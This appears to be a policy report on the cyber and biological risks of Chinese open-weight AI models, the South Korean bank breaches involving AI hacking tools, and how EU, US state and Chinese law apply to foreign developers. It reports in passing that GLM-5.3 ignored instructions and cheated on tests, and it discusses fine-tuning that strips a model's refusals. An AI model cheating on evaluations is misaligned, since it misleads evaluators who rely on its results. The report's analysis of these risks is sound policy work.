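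Anthropic sells closed models and benefits if customers think open ones are dangerous. But in an assessment published on 17 September, CAISI, which has no such interest, had already described GLM-5.3 as the most cyber-capable open-weight model. That supports Anthropic's account of the trend but does not by itself show that GLM-5.3 equals Mythos Preview.

Z.ai has made similarly strong claims about its own model. The company reported that GLM-5.3 had found 2,436 vulnerabilities in 269 software projects, some of them about 40 years old, according to SC Media's *Chinese AI model GLM-5.3 shows advanced bug-finding capabilities* (2026). It also reported that the model beat Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol on CyberGym, a test of finding real flaws, but did less well on other security and coding tests.

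Building exploits is only part of an attack. The security research firm Irregular ran GLM-5.3 through 13 multi-stage attack scenarios, and the model completed three at least once. AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026) reports that this was Irregular's best result for an openly available model, but that GLM-5.3 still trailed the leading models. *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that the model ignored instructions and cheated in separate tests. Evaluators therefore need to check how GLM-5.3 reached an answer before they credit it with the skill being tested.

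The US House Homeland Security Committee and the House select committee on China concluded from the September findings that Chinese models can no longer be assumed to be "safely six months behind the American frontier" in cybersecurity. That is fair for building exploits, but the results don't support it for cyber ability more broadly, where Epoch estimates a lag of six to seven months, with GLM-5.3 as the top open-weight model. The lag is short enough to worry about on either measure, and it is shortest for building exploits, one of the most dangerous skills.

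All these simulated networks are easier to attack than a well-run company's network. The Last Ones has no human defenders, was built with a route for the attack and does not penalise a model for setting off alarms. However, AISI made no special effort to get the best performance out of the open-weight models, whereas a determined attacker would.

### The South Korean bank breaches

According to *South Korean officials believe AI agents were used to hack several banks* (Smalley, 2026), attackers broke into at least seven South Korean financial institutions in late September and early October 2026 and exposed personal data on at least 68,000 people. Shinhan Bank reported about 25,000 affected customers, with names, telephone numbers, incomes and loan limits exposed. KB Kookmin Bank reported 119 affected customers and Hana Bank reported 89.

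Investigators found traces of ARTEX, an open-source hacking tool developed in China. Companies use such tools for penetration testing, in which they attack their own systems to find weaknesses. Lee (2026) explains in *How AI emerged as new threat in Korea's bank hacking crisis* that ARTEX automates the search for flaws and for ways to combine them into an attack. It relies for its reasoning on a separate language model, which the user can choose.

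On 7 October, the American security firm CrowdStrike identified that model as DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash, according to The Korea Times' *Chinese-speaking hacker possibly linked to AI-driven attacks on S. Korean banks* (2026). The attacker mainly used this model, but also made some use of GLM-5.3 and of Grok 4.6, a closed American model. CrowdStrike also found the Hong Kong server from which the attacker worked and a second server running ARTEX. It judged with moderate confidence that the attacker spoke Chinese and wanted money, and it did not link the attack to any known group.

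Much about the attacker is still uncertain. In one session the attacker entered a date of birth that would make the person 19, then asked an AI tool to write a CV for a 26-year-old security researcher educated in Guangdong. Lee (2026) reports in *Korea intensifies efforts to track hackers behind bank cyberattacks* that the police had not determined whether the attacker was one person or a group, and that most of the 28 internet addresses they had traced served to hide the attacker's location.

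There is good evidence that a criminal used a Chinese AI model in a successful attack on real banks. It is much less clear whether the attack depended on published weights. Reporters named the model but did not say whether the attacker ran a downloaded copy or paid for DeepSeek's hosted service. If the attacker used the hosted service, the published weights played no part, and DeepSeek had a chance to notice and stop the attack.

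Without V4.1-Flash, the attacker could also have run ARTEX on another model, and already had access to two. That one release therefore probably added little risk beyond that of the models already available, though the whole series of cheap and capable models may have mattered a great deal. President Lee Jae Myung said that people could now hack with AI "even without specialized skills", but nobody has shown publicly that this attacker lacked such skills.

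Weak defences contributed as well. Lee Eog-weon, who chairs South Korea's financial regulator, told parliament that the official response had been inadequate "even in some very basic areas". An older model, or a patient human with ordinary tools, might have got into the same systems. To find out, investigators would have to repeat the attack on copies of those systems, both with older and weaker models and without any model.

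There is little other evidence of misuse. The South Korean security firm Genians found several signs that Kimsuky, a North Korean hacking group, had experimented with language models on its own machines, where no provider could monitor them. Blanco recounts that on 6 October the AI researcher Nathan Lambert argued that the case for banning open models was weaker because nobody had publicly attributed a serious attack to GLM-5.3 in the month since its release. The next day, CrowdStrike named GLM-5.3 as one of the bank attacker's tools. The model had only a supporting role, so Lambert's argument still partly holds, but a month without known attacks is not much reassurance because victims may take longer than that to learn how they were attacked.

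### Open models in defence

Defenders use open-weight models too. After OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to analyse the attack. Investigators have to give a model malicious code and ask how it works, which a closed model's guardrails may block as an attacker's request. The records of a break-in may also contain passwords and customer data that should not leave the company, and an open-weight model can run on the company's own computers. A closed model with special access for defenders might have worked just as well.

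Software owners can use the same search for flaws that attackers use, and fix what it finds. Fasano and colleagues acknowledge that GLM-5.3's abilities can benefit defenders. But an attacker needs only one flaw that still works, while a defender has to find the flaw, write a fix and get every user to install it. Whether a release helps defenders on balance therefore depends largely on how quickly they can complete these steps.

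### The lag as preparation time

AISI describes the lag as preparation time, because defenders with access to the best closed models can find and repair flaws before attackers get similar abilities without guardrails. Defenders have enough time if repairs take fewer months than the gap between when they get the closed model and when an open equivalent appears.

| Defenders get the closed model | Repairs take | Open equivalent appears | Result |
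|---|---|---|---|
| Month 0 | 4 months | Month 5 | 1 month to spare |
| Month 0 | 8 months | Month 5 | 3 months of exposure |
| Month 2 | 4 months | Month 5 | 1 month of exposure |
| Month 0 | 4 months | Month 3 | 1 month of exposure |

If defenders get a closed model at month 0 and an open equivalent appears at month 5, an organisation that needs four months for repairs finishes a month before the open model appears. One that needs eight months is exposed for three. If the faster organisation gets access two months late, it is exposed for one month, the same as if the open model had appeared two months earlier. A government that cannot slow the release of open-weight models can therefore still help by getting closed ones to defenders sooner.

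Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April 2026 and gave it to selected defenders through a programme called Project Glasswing. They found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software. Z.ai published the weights of GLM-5.3 on 28 August, so the defenders had between four and five months, which had to cover repairing flaws as well as finding them. Most organisations were not in the programme and had to wait for others to send them fixes.

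South Korea's banks were already preparing when the attacks began. The Korea Times (2026) reported in late July that KB Kookmin was building an AI system to inspect its own security. Financial authorities had been discussing since June whether to relax rules separating banks' internal networks from outside ones, so that banks could use external AI services to find weaknesses. They were still considering the change in October, after the breaches.

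The calculation assumes that attackers have to wait for the open-weight model. Some will get past a closed model's guardrails earlier, and others will wait longer, until the open-weight model fits on cheaper machines. Epoch AI found in August 2025 that models small enough for consumer graphics cards matched the frontier within about a year.

Security fixes can also help attackers. Epoch AI's October 2026 report *AI can turn security fixes into working exploits before users receive an update* describes an experiment with Firefox, whose developers publish code changes before the update reaches users. Epoch had GLM-5.3 study the published fixes, and it turned them into working one-click exploits for six releases at a cost of roughly $1,000 each. A long lag between closed and open models does not help here, because the capable model is already public and each new fix points to a new flaw. Defenders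 would gain more by shortening the time between publishing a fix and delivering it.

### Biological risk

There is less evidence about biology, and AISI warns against drawing conclusions about other abilities from its cyber tests. The safety organisation SaferAI found GLM-5.2 only a few months behind GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 on both biological and cyber tasks, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*. GLM-5.2 refused none of the biological tasks, which were dual-use, meaning they involved knowledge with both peaceful and harmful applications. CAISI also found that the model blocked fewer sensitive biological questions than American models did.

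Making a weapon takes more than answers to such questions. Someone who wants to spread a disease also needs materials, equipment and practical laboratory skill, which a model can explain but not supply, whereas a hacker can do the whole job at a computer. A new open-weight model may therefore add less to the chance of a biological attack than to the chance of a cyberattack, though a single successful biological attack could do far more harm. There is also less experience to learn from, because few people attempt biological attacks. Özcan and colleagues warn that, without systematic tracking, people may discover only after a model's release that it has crossed a dangerous threshold.

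Preparation time also helps less in biology than in software. A software company can write a fix in days and send it to millions of machines overnight. The first Covid-19 vaccines took about eleven months from the publication of the virus's genome to authorisation, which was a record. With a five-month lag between closed and open models, even that pace would leave people exposed for about six months. In practice the exposure would be longer, because nobody can start on a vaccine for a pathogen that does not exist yet.

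Against biological attacks, defenders can use the lag only for general measures, such as screening orders for synthetic DNA, watching for unusual outbreaks and stockpiling protective equipment. These need laws, money and international cooperation, and usually take years. An exploit loses most of its value once users install the fix, but a method for making a pathogen more dangerous stays useful until there is a vaccine or treatment. A model whose weights are published today could therefore still help a biological attacker long after the software flaws it can find have been fixed.

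## Which laws reach a foreign developer that publishes weights

Testing before release is the most useful duty a regulator can impose on the developer of an open-weight model. Imposing it on a Chinese developer requires a law that applies to foreign companies, does not exempt open release and can be enforced abroad. The European Union's AI Act applies to Chinese developers and covers their largest open models, but it is hard to enforce against a company with no office or assets in Europe. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act do not exempt open models either, but they probably do not cover any current Chinese models.

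### Placing a model on the EU market

The AI Act applies to any company that places a general-purpose AI model on the EU market, wherever the company is based. Placing a model on the market means first supplying it in the EU "in the course of a commercial activity", whether or not anyone pays, according to the law firm Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which gives the Act's text as amended in July 2026. In the text the Council of the EU published in 2024, the Act's recitals (the explanatory paragraphs before its articles) list direct download as one way to do this. The European Commission's *General FAQ* also lists downloads, along with APIs, cloud services and models built into apps. DeepSeek therefore came under the Act when it made V4's weights available for download in Europe, even if it had no European customers.

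Under the Commission's guidelines, a developer can stay outside the Act by forbidding European use, if the ban is clear and unequivocal. A European company that builds the model into a product despite the ban takes on the duties of the model's provider, the Act's word for the company responsible for the model. The MIT licence on V4 contains no such ban.

### Lighter duties for open-source models

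The provider of a general-purpose model must normally write technical documentation for the authorities and give information to companies that build on the model. It must also have a policy for complying with EU copyright law and publish a summary of the training content. A provider from outside the EU must appoint a representative there.

Providers of free and open-source models need only the copyright policy and the training summary. According to the recitals, these two requirements remain because publishing a model does not necessarily reveal what data went into it.

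To qualify, a developer must publish the model's weights, along with information about its architecture and use, under a licence that lets anyone use, change and redistribute the model. V4's MIT licence clearly passes. Kimi K2's licence, which requires very successful products to display the model's name, may also pass, because the recitals allow a licence to require credit. GLM-5.3's licence probably fails, because it requires the largest companies to pass a security review before they can offer the model as a service.

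The recitals also deny the relief to developers who make money from a model, including through related services. Posting a model on an open site does not count as making money from it. DeepSeek gives V4's weights away but sells access to the model through its API, so a strict reading could deny it the relief.

### Systemic risk and the compute threshold

Open-source developers lose the relief from transparency duties if their model presents systemic risk, the Act's term for the large-scale harm that the most capable models might cause. Publishing weights provides some of the transparency those duties seek, but does not make a dangerous model safer. The recitals list "the potential to remove guardrails" and the way a developer releases a model among the influences on systemic risk.

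The provider of such a model must therefore write the full documentation, and a foreign provider must also name a representative. The provider must also test the model against hostile users, reduce the risks it finds, report serious incidents and protect the model from cyberattack. The duty to protect the model has little effect once the weights are public, but the testing must cover risks from the release itself.

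The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. The developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing that threshold or learning that it will. Developers plan training runs of this size in advance, so a developer that complied would notify the Commission well before release.

A rough calculation shows which Chinese models are likely to cross the threshold. Training takes about six operations per token for each active parameter, two to make the prediction and four to work out how to adjust the weights. The table uses an assumed 36 trillion training tokens for every model, the number Alibaba used for one of its 2025 models. For Kimi K3, it also uses an assumed share of active parameters of about 3%, the same as V4-Pro's.

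| Model | Active parameters | Estimated operations | EU threshold (10²⁵) | California and New York threshold (10²⁶) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 86 billion (assumed) | 1.9 × 10²⁵ | Above | Below |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 49 billion | 1.1 × 10²⁵ | Just above | Below |
| DeepSeek V4-Flash | 13 billion | 0.3 × 10²⁵ | Below | Below |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 10 billion | 0.2 × 10²⁵ | Below | Below |

V4-Pro is close to the EU threshold and would fall below it if DeepSeek had used fewer than 34 trillion tokens. On the other hand, the estimates leave out fine-tuning and the production of synthetic training data, both of which the Act counts, and only DeepSeek knows the true total compute.

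The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold if its capabilities or impact match those of the most advanced models. GLM-5.3 is an obvious candidate, whatever its training compute, because it can build working exploits. But a developer above the threshold can argue that its model does not match the most advanced ones, and Chinese companies can cite the capability lag as some evidence. The Commission could reply that a slightly weaker model without guardrails may be more dangerous than a stronger one with them. This is a good argument about risk, but it does not fit well with a test based on matching the most advanced models.

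### When a modifier becomes the provider

Under the European Commission's guidelines, a company that fine-tunes someone else's model becomes the provider of a new model only if the fine-tuning uses more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. Even then, the company has to document only its changes and any new training data. The guidelines are not legally binding, and the EU's Court of Justice could interpret the AI Act differently.

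The one-third rule excludes almost all fine-tuning. For V4-Pro, a third of the estimated total is about 3.5 × 10²⁴ operations. The hostile fine-tuning in *Deep Ignorance* used up to 300 million tokens, which on V4-Pro would take about 9 × 10¹⁹ operations, roughly one forty-thousandth of the threshold. A company could therefore remove a model's trained refusals and publish the result without becoming a provider. The rule protects the many small businesses that adapt models for harmless purposes, but the amount of computation is a poor measure of how much a modification changes the risk.

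### Enforcement in Europe

The duties on general-purpose models began on 2 August 2025, and the Commission has been able to enforce them with fines since 2 August 2026. V4, Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3 came out after the duties began, so their developers must comply now. Developers of models that were on the market before then, including DeepSeek's R1 and Kimi K2, have until August 2027 to comply.

The amendments that took effect on 27 July 2026 did not suspend or postpone these duties, as Steptoe's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter into Force* points out. They mainly delayed the rules for high-risk AI systems, such as those used in hiring and medical devices. Under *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), those rules now start in December 2027 for some uses and August 2028 for others.

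From 2 December 2026, the amendments also ban AI systems that make sexual images of real people without their consent. A system that wasn't designed for that purpose can still break the ban if such images are a foreseeable result and it lacks reasonable safeguards. When someone gets round the safeguards, the provider must take corrective measures. But the recitals say that what is reasonable depends on how the provider released the system, and they mention open-source releases. So EU lawmakers accepted that a developer can do less to correct a model after publishing it.

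Providers can show that they comply with the Act by following the EU's voluntary code of practice. The July amendments removed the Commission's power to give the code general validity across the EU, so a developer that doesn't sign can still show compliance in other ways. Özcan and colleagues cite a report that Mistral, a French developer of open-weight models, had committed to the code. The first list of signatories, which the Commission published in August 2025, also included OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, but no Chinese developer.

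DeepSeek may be preparing its own evidence. It commissioned an assessment of V4-Pro from Concordia AI that uses the Act's term "systemic risk" in its title and covers much the same dangers as the code. The assessment would also be useful in China, so it is only weak evidence that European law influenced DeepSeek.

The Commission's power to fine is only four months old, so any case against a Chinese developer would be at an early stage. Friedl (2025) writes that if a foreign provider fails to appoint a representative, the authorities can restrict or prohibit its model in the EU and fine the provider up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover. The fine would be hard to collect, because European officials cannot seize property in China and courts in most countries refuse to enforce another state's fines.

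A representative would make enforcement easier. It must check that the provider has written the documentation, keep a copy for ten years and answer the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models. If it has reason to think the provider is breaking the Act, it must resign and tell the AI Office why. Friedl notes that representatives can face fines themselves. A reputable firm would therefore hesitate to represent a developer it expected to break the rules. A developer that meant to ignore the Act would also have little reason to appoint a representative.

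The Commission's best leverage is the developer's future business in Europe. A public finding against a company could hurt it if it sells API access to European customers or wants European banks and hospitals to trust its models, but would do much less harm to a company that only gives its weights away. Ordering such a company to withdraw a model would in practice affect only future downloads.

### California and New York

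California's SB 53 has applied since 1 January 2026. The RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and covers frontier models "developed, deployed, or operating" in New York, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. Neither law exempts a developer because it is foreign or because it publishes weights.

Both laws cover models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the European threshold. Developers must publish a transparency report when they release such a model. Developers with more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year have further duties. Davis Polk's *New York joins California regulating development frontier AI models* explains that they must publish a framework describing how they assess catastrophic risks.

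By the estimates above, no model in the table comes near 10²⁶ operations. DeepSeek would have had to train V4-Pro on about 340 trillion tokens to reach that threshold, more than nine times the assumed amount. A model trained on 36 trillion tokens would need about 460 billion active parameters to reach it. Later training could narrow the gap for some models, particularly Kimi K3.1 Pro, but it would have to raise K3's estimated total more than fivefold to reach the threshold.

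The revenue threshold probably also excludes Z.ai from the duties of large developers, since the company reported revenue of about 312 million yuan ($43 million) for 2024. No reliable public revenue figures exist for DeepSeek and Moonshot, but their revenue matters only if they reach the compute threshold. Alibaba's revenue easily exceeds the $500 million threshold, but the company has not released the weights of its largest new model, Qwen4-Max.

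The version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in 2025 might have covered more Chinese models than the final law, because it also applied to models distilled from a frontier model if the distillation cost more than $5 million. American laboratories accuse Chinese companies of distilling their models, but a prosecutor would have had to prove it. The final law instead follows California's definition of a covered model, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations*.

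If a Chinese developer did cross the thresholds, the states could punish it only lightly. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* reports that lawmakers cut New York's maximum penalties by 90 percent, to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for any later one. The state's attorney general would also have to persuade an American court that it had jurisdiction over the company, and then find assets from which to collect. An American subsidiary or a large base of paying customers would make both steps easier.

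### A Chinese model in a European product

Suppose a developer in Shenzhen with no European office trains a model with 2 × 10²⁵ operations and publishes the weights under the MIT licence. A Dutch firm fine-tunes the model on job applications. An Irish company licenses the fine-tuned model, builds it into a product that ranks applicants, and sells the product to employers across the EU.

The Shenzhen developer has the most obligations. Because its model is above the threshold, it must notify the Commission, appoint a representative, write the full documentation, test the model and report serious incidents. All of these duties apply even though the model has an MIT licence.

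The Dutch firm has few obligations because its fine-tuning uses far less than a third of the computing power used to train the original model. If it doesn't know that figure, the Commission's guidelines let it use a third of 10²⁵ floating-point operations as the threshold for a model with systemic risk.

The Irish company is the provider of an AI system, meaning the finished product rather than the model inside it. Ranking job applicants is a high-risk use, so from December 2027 the company will have to manage the product's risks, document how it works and show that it meets the Act's requirements. The employers, which the Act calls deployers because they use the system, will have lighter duties.

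To document the product, the Irish company needs information about the model inside it. The amended Act requires the provider of a high-risk system and the suppliers of its parts to agree in writing what information and help the provider will receive. The amendments add fines for breaking this rule. Suppliers of free and open-source parts are exempt, but the exemption does not extend to general-purpose models. The Irish company can negotiate with the Dutch firm, but it has no contact with the Shenzhen developer. That developer may not know that the product exists, and a standard download licence does not commit it to answering questions.

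If the developer ignores its duties, the Irish company may lack a full account of the training data, the results of safety tests and a list of known faults. It can complain to the AI Office, but that does not produce the missing documents. It can also run its own tests, which may show that the product treats some applicants unfairly but will not show why.

Nobody has a clear duty to check what the fine-tuning did to the model's safeguards. The Shenzhen developer tested its own version, the Dutch firm does not count as the provider of a new model, and the Irish company must test how the product performs in hiring, but not whether it helps with cyberattacks. If the Dutch firm also posts its fine-tuned weights online, anyone can use a model whose safeguards nobody has tested since the fine-tuning.

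Two authorities would then have to share the supervision. Since 2 August 2026, the European Union has given the AI Office sole charge of many products whose maker also developed the model inside, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Artificial intelligence authority governance in Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation*. Here different companies made the model and the product, so the AI Office supervises the model and national authorities supervise the product. If employers report that the product is behaving strangely, the national authority can make the Irish company fix or withdraw it, but it has to ask the AI Office to pursue the developer.

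The Irish company could avoid much of this trouble by choosing a model with better documentation. If enough companies did the same, Chinese developers would come under commercial pressure to comply, and this would perhaps influence them more than the threat of a fine they can refuse to pay. The pressure will be weak until the high-risk rules begin, and it will not affect uses the Act does not class as high-risk.

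Under the EU's new Product Liability Directive, which member states must apply from 9 December 2026, software counts as a product, and a company that substantially modifies a product can be liable as its manufacturer. Someone injured by a faulty AI product can therefore sue a European seller without having to pursue the foreign developer of the model. The directive covers personal injury and property damage but not, for example, the unfair rejection of a job applicant.

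### Hosting sites, cloud companies and deployers

EU product law usually holds importers responsible for goods from foreign manufacturers. The AI Act also covers importers and distributors, but Osborne Clarke's text defines both only for AI systems, so nobody becomes the importer of a bare model by passing on its weights. New York's law is more explicit. Companies that only host, license or deploy other people's models, or build applications on them, are not frontier developers, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026).

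These companies can nevertheless see or stop some of what the developer cannot.

| Party | What it can see | What it can stop |
|---|---|---|
| Hosting site, such as Hugging Face | Who uploads a model and how often people download it | Further downloads from its own site |
| Cloud company that runs the model as a service | Its customers and, if its terms allow, their requests | Any customer's access, or the whole service |
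| Cloud company that rents out machines | Who pays and how much hardware they use | A customer's rental |
| Business that uses the model | Its own staff's use and the results | Its own use |

Regulators can easily reach Hugging Face, which has its headquarters in New York and an office in Paris. The AI Act keeps the EU's existing rules on hosting services, which require a host to deal with notices of illegal content but generally don't make it liable for content it does not know to be illegal. An authority could argue that a model published in breach of the AI Act is illegal content, though it is unclear whether a court would agree. Even if Hugging Face removed the model, people could get the weights from ModelScope, a Chinese site run by Alibaba, or from anyone who already had a copy.

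Hugging Face could do more by controlling access from the start. It already lets developers require users to identify themselves and request permission before downloading a model. If a regulator required this for the most capable models, the record of who first received the weights could help investigators and deter some careless users. However, the MIT licence lets those users share the weights freely, and the record would not include anyone who got a copy from them.

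The timing of an order to a hosting site matters more than its wording. When a developer sells access to a model before publishing the weights, as Moonshot does, a regulator could test the hosted model before publication and, if the results were alarming, tell Hugging Face not to accept the weights. DeepSeek released V4's weights on the same day it opened access to the model, which left no time for this.

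Cloud companies that run models as a service can best see how people use them. A regulator could require these companies to keep guardrails on powerful open-weight models, check the identity of heavy users and report serious incidents. It would not need the developer's cooperation, and the same rules could apply to American, European and Chinese models. Neither New York's law nor the AI Act's rules for model providers now impose these duties on a company that only hosts someone else's model.

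Such duties would also push some users towards rented machines, where nobody screens their requests. Identity checks on customers who rent enough chips for the largest models would cover few users of smaller models, and would do little to distinguish a company renting large clusters for ordinary research from one renting them for attacks.

Deployers are easy to regulate because most are ordinary businesses with offices and reputations. A bank can test a Chinese model before using it, restrict what it can access and switch it off if it causes problems. Those measures protect the bank and its customers from a faulty model, but not from a criminal who runs another copy on private hardware.

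## How the Chinese state promotes and limits open release

The Chinese government could order Moonshot or DeepSeek not to publish a model while the company still has the only copy. Chinese developers can't ignore such an order, although they may be able to ignore a fine from the European Union. Officials did not use this power to block DeepSeek V4, GLM-5.2 or Kimi K3, and *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* (Webster, 2026) concludes from this that they did not see those releases as an unacceptable risk. In October 2026, officials proposed export controls on the largest and most capable models, but the draft would still let developers publish the weights with little delay.

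### Why the state favours open weights

China is short of computing power. *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models* (Cheung and Wang, 2026) reports that DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, told investors in May 2026 that China had only 5% as much computing power as the United States, which put it two years behind. The paper also puts 2025 investment in AI at $350 billion or more for America's four biggest technology companies and less than $40 billion for their Chinese rivals. Evaluators find a much shorter lag, of a few months, between finished models, perhaps because Liang was describing the hardware and not what Chinese engineers get out of it.

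A developer needs chips to train its next model and to answer its users' requests. If it publishes the weights, other companies can answer many of those requests on their own chips. Cheung and Wang add that developers around the world improve the published models, but this benefit is less certain. A Brazilian company that fine-tunes Kimi K3 for its own customers does not speed up Moonshot's next training run unless it publishes what it learned.

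Open weights also help Chinese chipmakers. Most AI software runs on CUDA, the programming system for Nvidia's chips, and a rival chipmaker needs popular models that run well on its own hardware. When the weights are public, Huawei can adapt its software to a model directly, which may increase the use of domestic chips. Liang said that Chinese products were rapidly eroding CUDA's advantage, though it took four Huawei chips to match one of Nvidia's. But Graylin, Triolo and colleagues heard at the World AI Conference in Shanghai that Chinese developers still train their largest models mostly on Nvidia-class hardware, which they use through partners abroad (*Reporting Back from WAIC 2026*, 2026).

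The government also hopes for influence in developing countries, where free models attract people who cannot afford American services. Zhang Huibin, a Chinese law professor quoted by Cheung and Wang, calls this "using technology to carry rules" and expects countries that adopt the models to accept the accompanying technical standards. However, the MIT licence on DeepSeek's V4 imposes almost no conditions, and a government that downloads the weights can retrain the model without further dealings with China. Any influence probably comes from familiarity and later business. Webster suggests, for example, that people who use Alibaba's Qwen models may buy more Chinese cloud services.

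Finally, Chinese officials want to avoid depending on foreign providers. Zhang and a co-author argue that a foreign closed model sends data abroad, is outside Chinese oversight and can be withdrawn whenever its owner chooses. The American order that led Anthropic to switch off Fable 5 in June 2026 showed that the risk of withdrawal was real. A closed model from a Chinese company would keep the data in China and under supervision, but the company could still withdraw the model. Only users who hold the weights can run a model entirely offline and fine-tune it on classified data.

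This is a good argument for giving the weights to Chinese ministries, banks and military units, but a weak one for publishing them, because the government could ask DeepSeek for a private copy. The other motives do depend on wide publication, but they would weaken if China had enough chips to serve foreign users itself.

State policy explains only part of what companies do. Leaders of Chinese laboratories told Graylin that they had faced no government pressure to close their weights, and he judged that commercial considerations mattered more than political ones.

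### Xi Jinping's speech of July 2026

President Xi Jinping told the Shanghai conference on 17 July 2026 that China must "encourage open source and openness". He set out four views on the development of AI. The first called for openness and innovation, but the second called for greater awareness of risk and for keeping AI secure and controllable. He ended by urging better measures against loss of control. Some observers concluded that Xi had settled the question of open release, but Webster thinks they misread the speech.

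The language about open source also predates the models it now seems to describe. Webster traces it to a 2017 national AI plan, where it referred to sharing technology in general. Xi's pairing of openness with control resembles his 2014 statement that development is the foundation of security and security a precondition of development. Officials can quote him to support publishing either more or less.

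It is unclear what Xi meant by security, because Mandarin generally uses one word for security and safety. A leading AI safety researcher joked to Triolo that Xi's remarks "could have been written by me". But people close to China's regulators told Graylin that officials mainly mean information security and control over AI output, and that regulators pay comparatively little attention to biological and chemical misuse. The speech is therefore weak evidence that China would block a model's release because the model could help someone make a weapon.

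### Rules written for public services

China's main regulation on generative AI, the Interim Measures that took effect in August 2023, reflects this concern with content. It applies to companies that offer generative AI services to the public in mainland China and exempts organisations that develop or use the technology without offering it to that public.

A company whose service could influence public opinion must carry out a security assessment and file the service with the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator. Officials test the product and can delay its launch, so in practice filing works much like applying for a licence. Much of the testing concerns political and other forbidden content.

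DeepSeek must satisfy the regulator before it offers a chatbot to the public in China. Publishing the same model's weights is not in itself a service to the Chinese public, and a Brazilian company that runs them for Brazilian customers does not have to file anything. A Chinese company that builds a public chatbot on the weights must file its own service. Technical guidance from 2024 told such companies to use a base model that the authorities had already registered, so a developer that wants Chinese businesses to adopt its open model has a commercial reason to file it.

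Some of this control remains after publication because developers train political restraint into the weights. A dissident could remove the restraint by fine-tuning, but would still have to reach other people through Chinese platforms that check users' identities and monitor what they write. Webster doubts that fear of dissent will lead Beijing to stop open releases, and thinks a cyberattack on Chinese interests is a more plausible reason for it to do so.

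The AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0, which Chinese standards and cybersecurity bodies published in September 2025, deals more directly with open models. It supports open-source development but warns that flaws in a published base model can spread to models built on it, and that criminals can adapt open models. The dangers it lists include loss of human control and help with nuclear, biological and chemical weapons. The framework is guidance, not law, and it sets no level of ability above which developers must keep a model's weights private.

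### Proposals to sort models by risk

Several Chinese legal scholars want to fill this gap with tiered governance, in which the rules for releasing a model depend on its risk. Cheung and Wang describe a proposal that Chen Bing of Nankai University made in May 2026 at a meeting convened by the intellectual property court of China's Supreme People's Court. Under his proposal, developers would only have to file basic, general-purpose open-source technology with a regulator. Strategic and frontier technology would need a security assessment and be subject to export controls. Core technology that affects national security would in principle stay closed, or be opened only within strict limits.

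Huang Li, another scholar, would bar developers from publishing the weights of any model that someone could use to work out how to make components of biological or chemical weapons, or to find vulnerabilities in computer systems. Taken literally, the vulnerability criterion would cover a great many models. It would have stopped Z.ai from publishing GLM-5.3, which is unusually good at finding vulnerabilities, and it might also stop the release of an ordinary coding assistant, because finding flaws is part of programming. A workable rule would have to specify how many flaws a model must be able to find, or how serious they must be, before the ban applies.

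A group led by Zhou Hui of the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences has drafted a complete model law on AI. It would require permits for a list of especially risky activities and reduce the liability of people who release free, open-source AI if they have proper safety measures. The model law has no official standing. Cheung and Wang stress that the scholars wrote it as independent research, not at the request of the legislature or the government.

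Cheung and Wang argued in a 13 August 2026 article for the Jamestown Foundation, an American research organisation, that Beijing was converging on tiered governance. They cited the number of prominent scholars who supported it and an explainer for a general audience by 玉渊谭天 (Yuyuan Tantian), a commentary account run by the state broadcaster CCTV. Four days later Webster argued that the government had not decided how to balance openness against control.

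The evidence available that August fitted Webster's view better. Companies were still publishing their best models, and scholars' proposals do not show which option officials will choose. But officials were clearly considering limits. RANE (2026), a risk analysis firm, summarised a Reuters report of 7 July that officials had talked to Chinese AI companies about export restrictions or licences for advanced models, possibly including open-weight ones. The commerce ministry also discussed limiting foreign users' downloads of model weights, according to OODA Loop's *China weighs tighter export controls on AI models and chips*.

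People in and around the industry disagreed about whether such limits were necessary. In Shen (2026), Mark Witzke, a technology policy researcher, said that China might find models with abilities like those of Anthropic's Mythos "too dangerous to be released, especially in open form". A senior engineer at Z.ai told Cheung and Wang that open release changed little, because few people had the hardware to threaten China with the largest models and the United States already had better ones. This argument applies to foreign governments, but less well to criminals who rent machines for a few days.

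### Announcement No. 48

On 16 October 2026, the Ministry of Commerce (MOFCOM) and the Ministry of Science and Technology made the government's first formal proposal, which would add 40 technologies to China's catalogue of export controls (Announcement No. 48; 商务部, 2026). They also ordered companies to register certain exports of those technologies immediately.

Companies may not export technologies that the catalogue prohibits, and need a licence to export those it restricts. The government has used the catalogue to influence business deals before. In August 2020 it added content-recommendation technology, which gave Beijing a say in any sale of TikTok's American business. The new draft would prohibit 14 technologies and restrict 26. Of these, 23 concern AI, 12 solar power and five biomedicine. Public comments closed on 15 November, and the ministries had apparently not issued a final version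 by early December.

The annex to the announcement defines which large models the draft would restrict. As 荣 (2026), in *跑不了了，中国“AI禁令”震动全球*, explains, a model qualifies if it meets any one of these tests:

- its developer used at least 10²⁶ arithmetic operations to train it
- it has at least 2 trillion parameters
- its abilities rank among the top ten in the world

The draft also covers models of any size trained on sensitive data and used to provide services. It would restrict models trained on "important data" and prohibit the export of those trained on "core data", the most closely protected category in Chinese data law. These limits make sense because a model can memorise parts of its training data, and someone with the weights may be able to extract that data.

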